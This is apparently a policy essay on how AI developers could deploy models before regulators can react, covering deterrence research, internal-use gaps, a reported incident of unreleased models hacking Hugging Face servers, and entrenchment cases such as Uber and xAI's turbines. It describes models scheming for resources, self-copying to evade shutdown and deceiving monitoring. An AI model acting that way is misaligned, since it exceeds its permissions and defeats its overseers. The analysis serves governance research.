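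Finally, the formula assumes that a company won't release the model if it is refused permission. A company could ask, be refused and release the model anyway, but by then the authority would know about the model and could have prepared. This is Tarar's commitment problem again, and it makes silence more attractive to a company that expects a refusal.

### Certainty and severity

In the standard economic theory of law enforcement, the expected penalty is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, so doubling either has the same effect on someone who is neutral about risk. In the calculation above, doubling either the chance of paying or the amount raises the expected penalty from its starting value of 5.6 to 11.2. Greater certainty deters more than a larger penalty in the table only because a developer that is stopped or reversed also loses some or all of the value of its model.

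Research on crime suggests that certainty has a further advantage. *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, finds that longer prison sentences add little deterrence when sentences are already long. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced 25 years or more for a third. Police arrested them about 20% less often than a comparable group with one such conviction, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, much harsher federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and began to face adult penalties.

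The chance of being caught seems to matter more than the severity of the punishment. When the US government raised its terrorism alert level in 2002 and 2003, there were reportedly about 50% more police around the National Mall in Washington, and crime there fell. In an experiment in Minneapolis, doubling police patrols in high-crime places reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. The US National Institute of Justice also reports no evidence that harsher punishment makes convicted people less likely to reoffend, although that finding doesn't cover people deciding whether to break the law for the first time.

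Nagin thinks a penalty need not be severe to deter people, but it must be unpleasant enough to matter. In one experiment, people with unpaid court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced almost certain imprisonment, even for a short time. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells".

He also breaks certainty into the probabilities that an offender is caught, then prosecuted, convicted and punished. Nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the chance of being caught, so it supports giving an AI regulator better ways to discover unapproved steps but offers little support for a law that makes penalties automatic after discovery.

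Nagin distinguishes between police acting as "sentinels", whose presence discourages a crime before it happens, and as "apprehension agents", who arrest offenders afterwards. He believes most police deterrence comes from sentinels. Studies of rapid responses to emergency calls found no improvement in arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. An inspector inside a company would be a sentinel and would raise d, while an investigator who arrived after a release could only contribute to r.

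This carries over only in part. In September 1944, German forces occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, presumably because police officers on the street had never been able to see much of it. Unannounced internal use of an AI model is more like fraud in this respect. More officials would not deter it unless they could see inside the company.

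The evidence on companies is more mixed. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001. Each plant had a permit that limited its discharges into water and had to report them regularly, so the economists could compare its pollution with its limit. On average the plants discharged about a third of what they were allowed, but the worst discharged nine times its limit. Where enforcement was strong, larger penalties and more frequent ones both reduced pollution, and frequency had the greater effect. Each also reduced pollution more when the other was high.

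Other findings give severity more weight. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart, 2012) surveyed regulated facilities about hypothetical choices and found them equally sensitive to the size of a fine and its likelihood. In laboratory experiments that Earnhart and Friesen cite, severity had the larger effect. The chemical plant results are probably the better guide, because they show what companies did when real money was at stake.

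*What Works?*, a meta-analysis of 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime (Schell-Busey and Simpson, 2016), is a reason not to expect too much from any of these measures. Among measures that governments used on their own, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and the results were inconsistent; laws and punitive sanctions had no significant effect.

The chemical plants also differ from AI developers in that their reports usually showed the authorities whether they had broken a limit. "Certainty" in that study therefore means the chance of a sanction, not the chance of discovery. The study partly fills the gap in Nagin's evidence, which mostly concerns getting caught. Together the two bodies of research suggest that an authority needs to both detect unapproved steps and act on them. But neither covers companies that could finish something valuable before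 anyone found out.

The most awkward finding for a new regulator is that where penalties were both small and rare, increasing either their size or their frequency was followed by more pollution. The published version of the study, Earnhart and Friesen (2023), reports the same result. Their explanation is that some managers comply because they want to obey the law or cooperate with regulators, and that a small financial threat can displace this motive without creating much fear to replace it. If AI developers respond similarly, a small and seldom imposed fine for failing to ask permission could be worse than no fine, because companies that would have asked out of a sense of obligation might start to treat the fine as a price for not asking.

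## How capable models can be in use before outsiders know

An authority's chance of stopping an unapproved step early depends on when it finds out. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before they announce them.

### From training to announcement

The gap between a developer's use of a model and outsiders' knowledge of it opens during training, which has no clear end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company saved "snapshots" of Claude Mythos Preview at various points in its development and kept several versions, including one without safeguards. A rule that applied as soon as a model "exists" would have to specify which version counts. Outsiders may be able to see a data centre but not what is running in it.

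Employees then start using the model. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, before giving staff general access on 24 February 2026, it spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's own systems. This was the first time it had done such a check.

The most important use here is AI research, where a model writes code, runs experiments, generates training data and helps evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as permission to start a training run. A later order to switch the model off would not undo the research it had helped with.

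Developers usually let some outsiders, such as government institutes and safety organisations, test early versions of a model before its public release, but often for only a few days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists these testing periods, which an AI model compiled from public documents, with human spot checks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Government experts may therefore know that a model exists without having had time to find out what it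 can do.

The last stage is the announcement, which may come without a release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that it had a model capable of gold-medal performance in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but it did not plan to release the model for months (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a small group of partners. A company might never announce a model it keeps for its own use.

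### How long the gap lasts

The best evidence from 2026 is the six weeks between 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, and 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats this gap as a minimum. Anthropic published both dates, but for most models the only documented starting point is the day an outside tester received a version.

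| Model | Earliest documented point | Announcement or release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished pretraining, the main stage of training | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-5 | The evaluation group METR received a version on 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The UK institute began testing on 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
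| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research received a version on 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff got general access on 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | At least 6 weeks |

The figure for GPT-4 comes from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which also reports that OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, guessed in 2025 that the gap would be three to nine months. The documented gaps for 2026 are shorter, but they are minimums, so they don't show he was wrong.

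Delaney and colleagues believe the period of purely internal use has become shorter, and they compare about six months of OpenAI's own use and testing of GPT-4 with METR's three weeks of outside testing of GPT-5. These figures measure different things, and OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 for longer than three weeks, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Redwood Research gives a better reason to think the period has shrunk, which is that competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and evaluating them.

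Calendar time may also be the wrong measure of how far behind outsiders are. If AI speeds up research inside a company, the company will make more progress in six weeks than it used to, so the gap will grow even if its release schedule stays the same.

### Why the gap might widen

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, is the most detailed early analysis of internal deployment. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have two incentives to keep their most capable models in-house, and that these reinforce each other. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do their work is very valuable internally. Second, if that model helps build the next one faster, the leading company can extend its lead, and selling access would give competitors the same help. Stix and colleagues therefore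 expect companies to release less, and they thought in 2025 that governments might have little time left to act.

One danger is that a company hands its research over to a model without knowing that the model is "scheming", meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could then gain access to more and more of the company's resources. Another danger is that the models work as the company wants, and the company gains enough power unobserved to disrupt democratic institutions. This second danger is closer to a fait accompli, since a government might discover the company's position only when it was too late to do much about it.

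They recommend that companies test models for scheming before internal use, limit which employees can use them, and set up a board to oversee internal deployment. They also recommend that companies tell relevant government agencies about a model's capabilities and safeguards before internal use begins, and plan with governments for emergencies. In return, they suggest, a government could offer help with security or access to energy. These benefits would partly offset a developer's worry about giving notice.

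AI researchers are divided about whether companies will keep their best models to themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. Several others thought it would depend on the company, or that companies would do both. Twenty people are too few to support a forecast. But one participant described how a developer could keep a large model internal and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. This matters because the developer could then earn revenue while keeping its best model secret.

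### Could a company speed up its research in secret?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 blog post, considers the most extreme form of this possibility, in which a company goes through an "intelligence explosion" without the public knowing. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of AI research that capabilities grow extremely fast. The author expects one within a few years.

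A company might keep its best models secret for several reasons. They would be more valuable as researchers than as products, so it would care less about showing them to customers. It might hope that rivals would race less hard if they didn't know how far behind they were. It might fear that a thief could close the gap by stealing the model. It might also fear that public alarm about lost jobs or catastrophic risks could lead the government to slow the company down, shut it down or nationalise it. A company that kept quiet for this last reason, planning to reveal the result once it was too late to prevent, would be attempting a fait accompli.

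Funding is a harder problem, since investors like to see users and revenue. The post's guesses at the cost range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size before, including the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in current prices) and a $54 billion gas project in Australia, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company could also keep selling weaker models, or give limited access to a few rich clients such as trading firms. But investors would presumably want to know what they were paying for, and anyone the company told could leak the secret.

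The main argument is that AI could let a company keep its work secret by involving fewer staff. Secrets usually get out because too many people know them, and a large engineering project has so far needed hundreds of people. If AI systems did most of the work, a small group of scientists could direct thousands of them. The company could move its junior researchers to other projects, which would attract less attention than dismissing them. AI workers cannot leave the building or talk to a journalist, and the company can record everything they do and erase their memories. It could also use AI to watch its human employees' computers, pick out likely whistleblowers and keep them away from sensitive work.

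The author doubts that many people would listen if an employee spoke up anyway, because employees of AI companies have been making dramatic claims about their models for years. A claim that a model had caused real harm might get more attention. Huge new data centres would prove little, because companies are building them anyway and those that serve customers look much like those that run internal research. The whole episode might also last only a few months. After readers of the post replied that a whistleblower could bring evidence, such as logs of the model at work or internal correspondence, the author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers.

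The post describes a secret intelligence explosion as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and gives several reasons for doubt. Companies may need data from large numbers of customers to train their best models. They need electricity and computing power on a scale visible to satellites, and they must keep raising money, which is easier with a famous product. Employees may leak. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out, but this would not necessarily help the public at home. Soviet spies, for example, reported on the Manhattan Project while most members of the US Congress knew nothing about it.

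Commercial pressure seems to be the strongest of these objections. A company that holds back its best model loses customers to a rival that doesn't, and the post's author acknowledged that companies at the time rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. One commenter added that cheap models can often do much of the work of expensive ones, so the extra intelligence might not be worth enough to justify the secrecy. Mythos Preview has since weakened the objection a little, because Anthropic chose not to sell it generally even though it was well ahead of the company's public models. Anthropic did, however, announce the model and publish a long report about it.

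A model used internally can make staff much more productive without speeding up research as much, because research also has to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic concluded that the model would not compress two years of AI progress into one, the threshold in its safety policy, though it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

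### An unreleased model breaks into another company

The public can also be slow to learn that an unreleased model has harmed someone, as happened with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models carried out the attack from 9 to 13 July 2026, while the company was testing their hacking abilities. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into four accounts on other online services.

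Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, without naming OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the intrusion "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. OpenAI at first described another as a more capable "pre-release model", but corrected this a week later, saying it was a research prototype that the company had never meant to release and had now shut down and encrypted.

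The public therefore learned who was behind the attack 12 days after it began. OpenAI may not have known much sooner. It said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. If a developer can lose track of its own model for days, an authority that relies on the developer for information will find out at least as late.

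The incident also exposed a model that outsiders might otherwise never have heard of, but only because the victim was skilled enough to notice the hack and willing to go public. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### What the rules miss

Several governments have passed or proposed rules that might let outsiders learn about internal models without an accident exposing them. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release in most of them. But in January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a US federal bill, and found three gaps.

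A rule may not make clear whether it covers internal use, or may cover it without any means of enforcement. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements, but it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that ignored the requirements and kept its system in-house would break the law, but the ban on deployment would not apply.

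Most rules require checks at fixed moments, but a developer can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer under the California or New York law that assesses a model in January, then spends February retraining it on company data and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be a substantially different system, yet the developer may have had no duty to report the changes as they happened, because each was too small to matter under its own criteria. Small changes can add up this way, as they do in salami tactics, even if nobody plans it.

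Regulators often depend on developers to tell them which models exist. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer submits a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that when a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. Regulators could ask for more, but they would first need to know there was something to ask about.

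Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. An authority may need to know how powerful a model is to show that the law covers it, but may have no right to that information until it has shown that the law applies. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register. The state can learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which models they are using.

### What exposed hidden nuclear programmes

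States that wanted nuclear weapons have faced a similar choice between secrecy and openness, with much higher stakes. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang calls the states that chose secrecy "hiders". A hider expects other countries to attack or punish it if they find out early, so it accepts slower progress to stay hidden and hopes to reveal a finished weapon. Narang contrasts hiders with "sprinters", which build as fast as they can, and with states that develop a bomb under a great power's protection. Hiding has rarely worked, and in Narang's account South Africa is the only hider that built a bomb.

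Even South Africa failed to keep its nuclear weapons programme hidden. In 1977 Soviet and American satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and international pressure made the government abandon the site. The government still went on to build six weapons, which it admitted only in 1993, after dismantling them.

Syria nearly completed a nuclear reactor in secret. It spent about six years building the reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help, inside a plain building with no visible air defences, since these would have attracted attention. Early in 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside, and that September Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly before it could begin operating. Neither Israel nor Syria acknowledged what had been there. Their silence probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, because it could not easily object to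 the strike while denying that it had a reactor.

Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme ended because Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute, spent years informing the CIA about it. He left for the United States in January 1988, and the American government then forced Taiwan to shut the programme down. Iraq hid its programme better. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and Western intelligence services missed most of this work. Inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

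Insiders, photographs and inspectors with a right of entry exposed these programmes. All three could expose a hidden AI model too, although the photographs would have to come from inside the company. A satellite picture of a suspicious reactor is strong evidence by itself, but a picture of a data centre shows an ordinary commercial building, whichever model it runs. An outsider could also check whether a company has more computing capacity than it needs to serve its customers, and ask what the excess is for. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions this method but says it would be very hard to apply, since the public doesn't know how much computing each model needs.

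The bigger difference is how long the secret has to last. Israel had years to notice the Syrian reactor and needed most of them, but a developer needs to hide a model for only a few weeks or months. An authority that took six years to discover Mythos Preview would have found it years too late. The poor record of states that tried to hide nuclear projects is therefore weak evidence that a developer would fail to hide a model.

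The nuclear record is more useful for understanding motives. Syria and Iraq hid their nuclear work even though an air strike had already destroyed one of Iraq's reactors, so the threat of severe punishment did not stop them and may have led them to hide it better. A heavy penalty for building a dangerous model could likewise lead a developer to hide its work better instead of stopping.

### Good reasons to keep a model quiet

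Most secrecy about unreleased models probably has an innocent explanation, such as unfinished testing or the protection of trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that the share of computing power a developer gives to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and rivals could learn from news of a large training run what was coming well before release. They might then speed up their own internal research, so openness could make a race worse.

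Security is the other main reason. A thief who wants to catch up with the leading developers would prefer their internal models to the older ones they sell. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it designs its models. Details of safeguards are also sensitive, because they could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get around those safeguards. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report their defences against dishonest employees only to regulators, in a confidential annex.

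Delaying a model's release can protect the public. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

None of these reasons prevents a company from informing the authorities. Government bodies were among the outside testers of Mythos Preview, so some officials knew about it before the public did, though perhaps only shortly before. Deterring a fait accompli depends far more on what the authorities know than on what the public knows. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish only general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. These details could include the tasks a model does, how long it works without human direction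 and how much of its work an expert checks. A developer could tell regulators at once which family a new model belongs to and publish that information later.

Confidentiality would protect trade secrets if regulators can maintain it, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may still be alarmed by what they read and act on it. The researchers argue that developers should accept this risk because finding a dangerous practice early is better than having an accident. A developer that expects officials to overreact may disagree, and it can cite trade secrets and security as reasons for saying nothing.

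## Why a deployment becomes harder to undo with time

An authority that learns of a model six weeks after its deployment can still order the developer to stop using it, but the order will probably be harder to carry out and achieve less than it would have on the first day. Entrenchment is this growing difficulty of undoing a deployment. It happens in several ways, some within hours and others over years.

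### What takes hold, and how fast

Copies of the weights spread fastest. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the best open models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even a model that never leaves the company exists in many copies, because training uses many chips at once and saves numerous checkpoints. The company can delete them all, but nobody knows how to prove to an outsider that it has. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes one cluster of a few chips, so a stray copy is easy to use and hard to find.

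People who obtain a copy can also change it. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that a leaked system able to improve itself might become extremely dangerous only months or years after the leak. They are unsure whether the spread of AI does more harm than good, since it can also strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating.

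Methods spread more slowly than files, but an authority can do even less about them, because deleting a model leaves its builders' knowledge intact. Engineers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals who hear that a technique works have a reason to look for it themselves. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

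Customers and public bodies come to depend on a model as they build software around it and drop their old tools. They can often switch to a competitor's model, so they may depend heavily on AI without depending much on one company's model. Switching is harder for a government department that needs a supplier with security approval.

Data centres and power plants take a long time to build and are expensive to abandon. The developer can use the same buildings for another model if an authority objects only to the current one, but if the authority objects to the plant, each machine installed makes reversal more expensive.

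Finally, a deployment gains political support over time. Customers complain about losing a service, investors want to protect their money, and local politicians value the jobs and taxes.

The table gives rough judgments of what an authority could still undo. A very popular product could entrench itself faster than this.

| Channel | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model on the developer's own computers | The developer can cut off access and lock up the files | The same, unless someone has stolen a copy | The same, but a thief has had longer to try |
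| Copies of an open-weights model | Websites can remove the files, but people who downloaded them keep theirs | Large hosts can remove modified versions too | Almost nothing |
| Methods | Staff can keep them confidential | Some hints have reached rivals | Rivals probably use them |
| Dependence | Nearly all users can return to what they used before | Early adopters need some time to switch | Large users need a replacement and a transition period |
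| Physical plant | The company can cancel orders | Building can stop, at a loss | The company can close or reuse a working plant, at a large loss |
| Political support | Few people have a reason to object | Customers object individually | Customers, investors and local officials may lobby together |

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off after a year almost as easily as after a day, but more people will suffer or protest after a year. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that even a leading product can be switched off. Within hours of an open-weights release, the authority can no longer reverse it, however willing it is. Even when a model runs only on the developer's computers, customers keep its answers and can use them to train other models.

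### The authority's eight weeks

The effect of rising costs on an authority is easy to calculate. Suppose that withdrawing a model would avoid harm worth 50. Withdrawal would cost 10 on the day of release, and the cost rises by 5 a week. These numbers are invented. After *t* weeks, reversal is worthwhile only if:

50 > 10 + 5*t*

An authority gains 40 by reversing the deployment at once and 20 by reversing it after four weeks. After eight weeks it gains nothing, because reversal would then do as much harm as it prevents, even though the model is as harmful as ever. A developer that can predict this needs only to delay the authority for eight weeks, which raises the developer's expected gain from acting first.

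| Change | Weeks until reversal stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Starting cost is 5 | 9 |
| Cost rises by 2.5 a week | 16 |
| Harm avoided falls by 3 a week | 5 |
| Harm avoided rises by 5 a week | Never |

Halving the starting cost gives the authority one extra week, while halving the rate of increase gives it eight. The authority would therefore do better to slow a model's spread while it investigates, for example by stopping the developer from signing up new customers, than to make the eventual withdrawal a little cheaper.

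When an authority considers withdrawing a model, the only harm that counts is the harm withdrawal would still prevent, not damage already done. After an open-weights release, the preventable harm may fall almost to zero on the first day. But if a model's users keep finding more dangerous things to do with it, the authority keeps its reason to act however long it waits.

Officials don't know in advance that the harm is 50. They may want to wait for test results, and in this example a four-week test uses up half the available time. They also don't bear all the gains and losses themselves. If the harm avoided is spread thinly over the public while the complaints go to one minister, the minister may give up well before the eighth week.

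### Uber and its riders

Uber's early history shows how customers can make a deployment politically harder to reverse. When Uber began, most large cities regulated taxis heavily, often requiring a special licence that was very scarce, and its service was of doubtful legality in many of them. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses Uber as its main example of a company for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Some of these companies enter a market quickly and try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. A credible promise from officials not to enforce a law, which is a form of acquiescence, suits them almost as well as an amendment to it.

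In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored an order from transit regulators to stop. It sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. The riders became politically useful in 2015, when New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed capping the company's growth. Uber offered free rides to people willing to protest at City Hall, and riders and drivers it contacted through its app sent more than 20,000 emails in five days. It also added a "de Blasio" button to the app that showed a predicted 25-minute wait for a car and directed users to a petition. The city dropped the plan that July. By then, according to a news report that Barry and Pollman cite, the approach had succeeded in about 30 North American markets.

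Collier, Dubal and Carter's *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* examines Uber's disputes in American cities, state legislatures and courts. It uses the term "disruptive regulation" for a pattern in which a newcomer disregards existing rules and lawmakers later write separate ones for it.

The approach failed in France. A new law made the company's UberPop service illegal, but Uber kept it running, paid its drivers' fines and continued to advertise on the radio. Uber could absorb the fines, but it suspended UberPop in July 2015 after police detained two of its executives.

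Uber's victory in New York was also temporary. In 2018 the city limited the number of ride-hailing vehicles, but it let those already on the road continue because it was no longer willing to undo three years of growth. A company that loses to one authority may still win by appealing to a higher one. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, rejected rules that Uber and its rival Lyft had campaigned for, and both companies left. They returned a year later, after the state legislature overrode the city.

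Other companies never grew enough to have a lobby. The internet television company Aereo went bankrupt in 2014 after losing in court. Barry and Pollman quote a commentator who thought Uber had already grown too big for regulators to stop it the same way. They also caution that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is breaking the law deliberately, because a company with a new business model can often argue plausibly that old rules do not apply to it.

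An AI developer could mobilise its customers through its app, as Uber did. But Uber's riders were defending a service they thought was much better than a taxi, whereas people who lose one chatbot can often find a similar one within minutes. Customers may therefore fight harder against a rule that restricts every developer than against an order to withdraw a single model.

### xAI's gas turbines

The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is about electricity, but it shows dependence and physical infrastructure building up during a dispute. In June 2024 xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines, without having applied for air permits. The county health department considered permits unnecessary for temporary turbines, according to the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). Opponents asked the department to order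 a halt. Their *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) notes that the department had ordered another operator to stop as recently as 2021, and quotes a source close to xAI who said the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days".

The turbines were still running in June 2025, when lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it might sue. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the lawyers said no 364-day exemption existed for turbines and that the period had passed anyway. On 2 July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines with emission controls. The health department said that xAI had met all applicable rules, according to the Tri-State Defender, and the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, praised the decision. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) objected that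 xAI had installed 35 turbines without permits. The county therefore got a smaller and cleaner plant, but only after letting the original one run for about a year.

According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an xAI executive had said at a public meeting in Memphis that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did there. Its next power plant, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, supplied a second data centre, Colossus 2. On 25 July 2025 xAI told Mississippi's environmental agency that it believed it could install turbines there without permits. Four days later the agency agreed that the turbines were exempt as "mobile" equipment if they stayed on trailers and left within twelve months. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

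| Date | Place | Turbines installed without an air permit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 |
| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 |
| August 2025 | Southaven | 3 |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 |
| April 2026 | Southaven | 33 |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 57 |

The figures up to January 2026 come from the NAACP's complaint. The April figure is from Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, and the June figure is from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

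In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency ruled that turbines of this kind need permits before they can run. Nearly two weeks later, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, a drone with a thermal camera recorded turbines operating in Southaven. xAI obtained a Mississippi permit for a different plant on the same site, which would have 41 turbines producing 1,200 megawatts. The permit limits that plant to about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines already there could emit about 1,700 tons a year while producing less than half as much power. xAI could evidently have built a cleaner plant, but it would have had to wait for it.

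The NAACP sued in April 2026 and asked in May for an order to shut the turbines down while the case continued. xAI argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that Mississippi had already accepted the turbines as mobile. It also argued that only the executive branch should enforce the Clean Air Act, which would make citizen lawsuits unconstitutional, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

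By then a government department was relying on xAI. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit on national security grounds (Kolodny, 2026, *Justice department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*). ESG Dive reported that a Defense Department official told the court that xAI's model Grok was one of only four frontier models able to support national security work. Mississippi's governor wrote in support of xAI, citing about $20 billion of investment. In August xAI warned in court papers that without the turbines Grok would "largely cease to function", harming hundreds of millions of users (quoted in Benzinga, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown*).

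A shutdown twelve months earlier would have stopped three turbines. The company had created most of the hardship it described by expanding during the dispute, and American courts often give less weight to hardship that defendants bring on themselves. The company also had a strong incentive to make the harm sound large.

The court has so far let the case continue. On 19 October 2026 it refused to let the Justice Department end the suit, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from lawyers for the NAACP. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP could sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air quality plan. The ruling did not decide whether xAI had violated the Act, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP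 Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out, so that question was still open fifteen months after the first turbines reached Southaven.

If xAI loses, the maximum penalty is $124,426 for each day of violation, or about $57 million from August 2025 through October 2026. Even if the court counted each of the NAACP's three claims separately, the total would be about $170 million, less than 1% of the investment the governor cited. An order to stop the turbines would matter far more to the company.

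xAI's conduct is only partly a fait accompli. The company told Mississippi of its plans before the turbines arrived, and officials in both states agreed that it needed no permit. It did not have to defy them. The objections came from residents and later from a federal agency, while other parts of the federal government took the company's side. A developer facing divided authorities may not need to outlast all of them if one becomes dependent enough to defend it.

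### *The Closing Window*

Uber and xAI each made one deployment harder to undo. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks whether governments could still restrain the development of advanced AI as a whole if they decided to.

The answer depends on what restraint would require, so Barnett assumes a plan based on an earlier proposal for an international agreement. Governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that could make the limit ineffective. Each country would let others check its compliance. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett assumes are not catastrophically dangerous.

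Barnett identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Pathway | How governments lose the option | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips become untraceable | Smuggling, stockpiles and uncooperative states leave too many unmonitored | Difficult |
| New chips become untraceable | Production spreads beyond the few present factories | Difficult |
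| Monitoring fails | Someone finds a way to deceive the checks, or states stop trusting them | Possible |
| Distributed training | Many small, permitted clusters train one large model together | Difficult |
| Algorithmic progress | Dangerous models need less and less computing | Almost impossible |
| New methods, or longer running times | Models become dangerous without a large training run | Almost impossible |
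| Research restrictions fail | Researchers or AI systems keep improving the methods | Difficult |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that all copies are gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases such a model | Small, unmonitored clusters can run it | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases an autonomous model | The model copies itself and evades attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
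| Dependence and public support | Restraint becomes costly and unpopular | Difficult |
| Company influence | Developers lobby and may use AI for propaganda | Possible |
| States refuse inspection | Rivals cannot trust one another to comply | Possible |
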